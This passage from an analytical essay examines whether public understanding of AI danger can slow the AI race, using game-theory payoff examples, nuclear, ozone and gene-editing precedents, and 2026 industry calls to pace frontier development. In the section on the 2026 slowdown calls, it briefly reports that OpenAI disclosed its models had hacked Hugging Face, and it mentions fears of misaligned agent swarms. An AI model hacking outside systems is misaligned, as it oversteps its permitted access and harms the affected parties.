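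If the danger is large enough, however, developers don't need to trust each other to hold back. Suppose the loss were 1.5 when one developer raced and 3 when both did. If its rival raced, a developer would get −1 from racing and −0.5 from holding back. Each developer would then hold back whatever it expected the other to do.

In all these cases, whether knowing the danger slows a developer depends on how much danger its own decision to race adds. Harris's remark about fear leaves this out. The head of one of several leading companies can be terrified that everyone will lose and still race, believing that the other companies would create almost as much danger on their own.

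Restraint is also harder with more rivals, at least if one racer is enough to spoil it. If a company has four rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back independently of the others, the chance that all four hold back is about 66 percent. With seven rivals, it is about 48 percent.

### Is the race inevitable?

Harris wants people to call a different path "difficult" instead of calling the race "inevitable", because people work on difficult problems and give up on inevitable ones. He asks whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if no one on Earth wanted it. They would not, but in the prisoner's dilemma two developers who understand their situation correctly still end up in a race that neither wants. Some people who call the race inevitable are making this argument, and asking them to imagine a world where no one wants AI does not answer it. Harris needs to convince them that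 the danger is large enough to change the payoffs.

The belief that AI was inevitable probably helped start the race to build it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. That year they helped found OpenAI, which became a competitor to Google. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

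Amodei defends Anthropic's part in this as a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the safety improvements don't justify this if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

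People who know a technology well can also be wrong about what is inevitable. In the April 2026 interview in The Singju Post, Harris recalls that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said in the 1960s that it was too late to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The satellites, seismic monitoring and international inspectors that Harris mentions helped limit the spread, as did American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own weapons.

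### The nuclear test ban

Harris's best-known precedent is the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In his TED talk, he says nations signed it once people clearly understood the harmful side effects of testing.

Public understanding of fallout contributed to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died months later. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis later collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth to measure how much radioactive strontium children were absorbing. Protests against fallout helped bring the nuclear powers into negotiations in 1958. Public opinion also mattered when the treaty went to the Senate. Kennedy told advisers in August 1963 that letters to Congress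 were running about fifteen to one against it, and he encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. By September around 80 percent of Americans supported the treaty in polls, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

But people had known about fallout for years before the governments agreed. In the meantime, the Soviet Union ended a voluntary pause in testing, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought both sides close to war. The treaty's scope then depended on verification. Each side could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory, but some underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty allowed underground tests.

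The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty, and France and China refused to sign. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public, but it did not stop the arms race, and Harris's comparison with AI depends on its having done so. An equivalent agreement on AI might end the incidents that people notice while companies continued to build more powerful systems in private.

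### Ozone and gene editing

Public understanding led to action faster with the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals called CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the government banned most of these sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs.

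The agreement also suited the countries and companies that mattered most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs was therefore the best choice for the United States whatever its rivals did. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

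Harris's account of human germline editing, or changing genes in a way that children inherit, is less accurate. He says the United States and China coordinated to prevent this research once the risk of unintended genetic changes became clear. Scientific academies from the United States, China and Britain did hold a summit in 2015, and its organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies at that stage. But the US and Chinese governments signed no agreement, and each has its own rules. Moral objections also predate the evidence Harris cites, since a European treaty prohibited heritable changes in 1997.

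These rules did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The restraint has mostly lasted, but countries have had little reason to race. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having doctors screen embryos, and an edited baby would give no country an economic or military advantage for decades.

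A narrower AI system could replace a frontier model in some jobs, such as designing drugs. But it would not provide the general economic and military advantage that governments hope to gain, so no AI company can sell a safer version of the same product, the way DuPont could.

### Social media and the wider list

Harris uses social media as his example of failure, because people did not confront the companies' incentives in time. He also points to a recent success in Australia, which since December 2025 has required social media companies to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Harris says this made other governments willing to do what had seemed too extreme.

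The Australian law shows how shared knowledge can help people act. A parent who keeps a child off social media may isolate the child if every classmate is on it, and may not know how many other parents want to do the same. A law solves this problem for all of them at once. But Australia did not need to trust any other country before acting, because its children could benefit even if no other country copied the law. A government that slows its AI companies could lose more if its rivals carry on.

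Several of the other examples Harris gives in the interview of enemies cooperating need correcting. He says the first American and Soviet arms control talks followed the film *The Day After*, but the two countries had agreed to the test ban twenty years before it came out. India and Pakistan signed their treaty on the waters of the Indus in 1960, when they were at peace, not during a shooting war as he says. His point is better supported by the treaty's survival through several later wars, until India suspended it in 2025.

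He also mentions that the Soviet Union and the United States worked together during the Cold War against smallpox, which has since been eradicated. But the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time, so cooperation on a shared danger did not mean that either side could trust the other with the virus.

### Why rivals might keep racing

A vivid account of AI can make the prize seem larger as well as the danger. Suppose a message convinces developers that the winner will get 5 instead of 4, while the expected loss stays at 1.5. A developer whose rival holds back can now expect 3.5 from racing and only 3 from holding back, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Something similar happened in 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American bomb project, although Germany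 never came close to building a bomb.

Harris's phrase "country of geniuses" could have the same effect on someone who believes AI will be that capable but doesn't believe it is dangerous. President Trump seems to hold both views. He told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and *The AI safety debate* in The Indian Express reports that he called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Harris replies that if leaders understood AI as uncontrollable, they would see that nobody can win such a race. He says that Trump wants to be commander-in-chief himself, and that Xi Jinping doesn't want AI he cannot control either. This is plausible, but it requires leaders to accept both that AI will be very capable and that they could not control it.

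A promise to hold back may also lack credibility. In the assurance game, even a developer that plans to race is better off if its rival holds back (2.5 instead of 0). A developer that intends to cheat therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Rivals that publicly agree about the danger may therefore still have no reason to believe each other's promises.

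Inspections can help with this, even if neither rival worries about AI. In the first table, where racing carries no danger, a secret racer gets 4 if it escapes detection and 2 if inspectors catch it in time for the other side to catch up. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, it gets 4 − 2*q* on average. When *q* is more than one half, this is less than the 3 each side gets when both hold back, so good inspections could persuade rivals not to race.

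The difficulty is setting up such inspections. Harris notes that training a frontier model takes large clusters of advanced chips, which only a few countries can make. Inspectors could look for big data centres, and chips could transmit their location. He cites a paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how this might work, and admits that such a system would need extraordinary investment. His host, Chris Williamson, objects that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with far less computing power than its rivals, so future projects may be easier to hide.

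An AI agreement would also be harder to check than a test ban because progress in AI is not a single event like an explosion. A data centre training a dangerous model could look the same from outside as one serving customers, so inspectors would have to look inside. Each side would then have to show its rival's inspectors some of the secrets it is trying to protect.

Shared knowledge of a danger may not slow a race if there is no way to check compliance. Everyone involved in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 understood that plague and anthrax were dangerous, but the treaty had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

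### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 many of the people building AI said publicly that it might be moving too fast. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

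The letter is a good test of Harris's theory because it made private opinions public. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Executives who before July could only guess what researchers at rival companies thought could now all read the same list of names.

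The common knowledge this created was fairly limited, however. Nobody who signed promised to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to brake rather than a pause, and that they disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one is willing to stop alone. Developers who read these comments learned that their rivals were worried but expected the race to continue.

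In an earlier essay, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make the models safer.

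His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. This was a sensible first step because evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps its promises.

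Rivals responded within hours or days. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei, and that Altman agreed to give evaluators the same access. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to The Indian Express, he said companies already had strong incentives to make AI safe, and gave the example of Meta delaying an AI agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same.

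Public understanding seems to have contributed little to this. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates Jacob Coxon's viral post about resigning from Anthropic to 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay. The post may have affected the timing, but the reasons Amodei gave came from inside the industry, and the public learned about them afterwards. Dangerous behaviour by real systems seems to have changed developers' minds more than any explanation of AI did.

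Self-interest may also have made agreement easier. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else, and a leader loses less than its followers if everyone slows down together. Some investors and executives suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, whatever their motives. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

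### How much the companies slowed down

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements, since a company that planned to race would be less willing to take them. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its security incidents, according to The Indian Express. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, but that Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

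Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The law Amodei proposes would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and six of those would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models.

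The gap between 84 days and a year or more is a fair measure of how much further a company would go if a law bound its rivals too. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Others want far more than he does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

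### Talks between the United States and China

A law that bound every American company would not bind Chinese ones. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) describes an interview in which Amodei said the hardest dilemma was that China might not slow down when Western companies did, because the military incentives are so strong. He wants an agreement with China but also wants to keep it from getting ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

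To China, this can look like an offer to freeze the race while America is ahead. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The two developers in the tables started level and received the same payoffs, so both could gain from holding back. A country that is behind may see an agreement as a promise to stay behind, and may refuse it even if it fears AI as much as its rival does.

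The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could give each side better evidence that the other has also had trouble controlling its systems, though a hotline alone does not slow anyone down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban.

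A hotline is far from an agreement on the pace of AI development. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump opposes slowing it because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. In the assurance game, a developer that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, so statements like this give Chinese leaders a reason to keep racing even if they fear the danger.

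### Making opinion visible

Harris thinks people who want a different path don't yet know how many others want one too. He says a movement "has to see itself". His answer is the Human Movement, which the Center for Humane Technology presents as a way for ordinary people to have a say. Its allies range from child safety groups to organisations worried about extinction.

Harris defines the movement broadly. In the interview, he counts parents who campaign for schools without smartphones, states that deny AI legal personhood, and people who turn their phone screens grey to make them less tempting. "Everyone is almost already a member," he says. This definition makes the movement look large, but politicians can learn little from it about what the members want. They cannot infer, for example, that someone who turns their phone screen grey would accept slower medical research in return for safer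 AI.

He also described a planned national dialogue in which people would go online to propose rules for AI and vote on one another's ideas. It is modeled on online consultations in Taiwan, which the former digital minister Audrey Tang helped develop and which highlight proposals supported by otherwise opposed groups. Harris imagines a web page showing that 600,000 people have voted and that 96 percent of them want international limits. Such a page could create common knowledge as an ordinary poll doesn't, because the voters would see the result and know that the others could see it too.

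There is good evidence that correcting people's beliefs about one another can change what they do. In an experiment published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. In that group, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others.

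Those men could act once they learned that their neighbours would not disapprove, but voters who learn that other voters want to slow AI still have to get a government to do it. A dialogue that anyone can join would also attract people who already care about AI, so officials could reasonably doubt that 96 percent of its voters represented the country. The show of hands that Harris describes at Davos has a similar problem. He says everyone in the room rejected the future they were heading for, but they had just heard him describe it, and raising a hand did not commit them to giving anything up.

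Visible public opinion could still influence a race inside one country. If executives saw overwhelming support for limits, they might expect a law that would bind their rivals, and so have less reason to hurry before it passed. Harris also favours boycotts of unsafe companies, which would directly reduce the rewards of racing.

Public concern about AI could slow or encourage a race between countries. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as American voters do, evidence that the United States is ready to hold back would make it safer for them to do the same. If they think the danger is small, they would conclude from the same evidence that they could take the lead by racing alone.
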